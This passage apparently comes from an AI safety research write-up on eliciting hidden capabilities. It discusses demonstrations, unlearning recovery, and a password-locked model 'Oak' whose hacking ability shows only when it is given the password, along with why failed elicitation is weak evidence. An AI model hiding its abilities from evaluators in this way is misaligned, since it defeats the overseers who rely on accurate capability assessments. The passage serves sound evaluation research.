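Successful elicitation proves that a model already had a capability, provided the method didn't teach it. In the UK exercise, a single demonstration raised most models' scores at tic-tac-toe to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration, and the higher scores are weak evidence that it could play before. By contrast, a single programming solution can't teach a model to solve hundreds of different problems. The same caution applies to attempts to recover knowledge after unlearning, since the recovery method may teach it again.

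A model can have a capability that elicitation fails to reveal. Oak's hacking score improved when it was given the password, but not when it was trained to stop refusing requests or trained on other tasks. An evaluator who had tried only those two kinds of training would have wrongly concluded that Oak had no hidden ability.

Failing to find a hidden ability is some evidence that the model lacks it if the same method has worked on comparable models with a known hidden ability. The evidence is much stronger if evaluators trained the model on good demonstrations of the task than if they only tried a few prompts. But good demonstrations may not exist if the model is better at the task than the people and models available to demonstrate it. Evaluators would then have to rely more on reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes shows the hidden ability.
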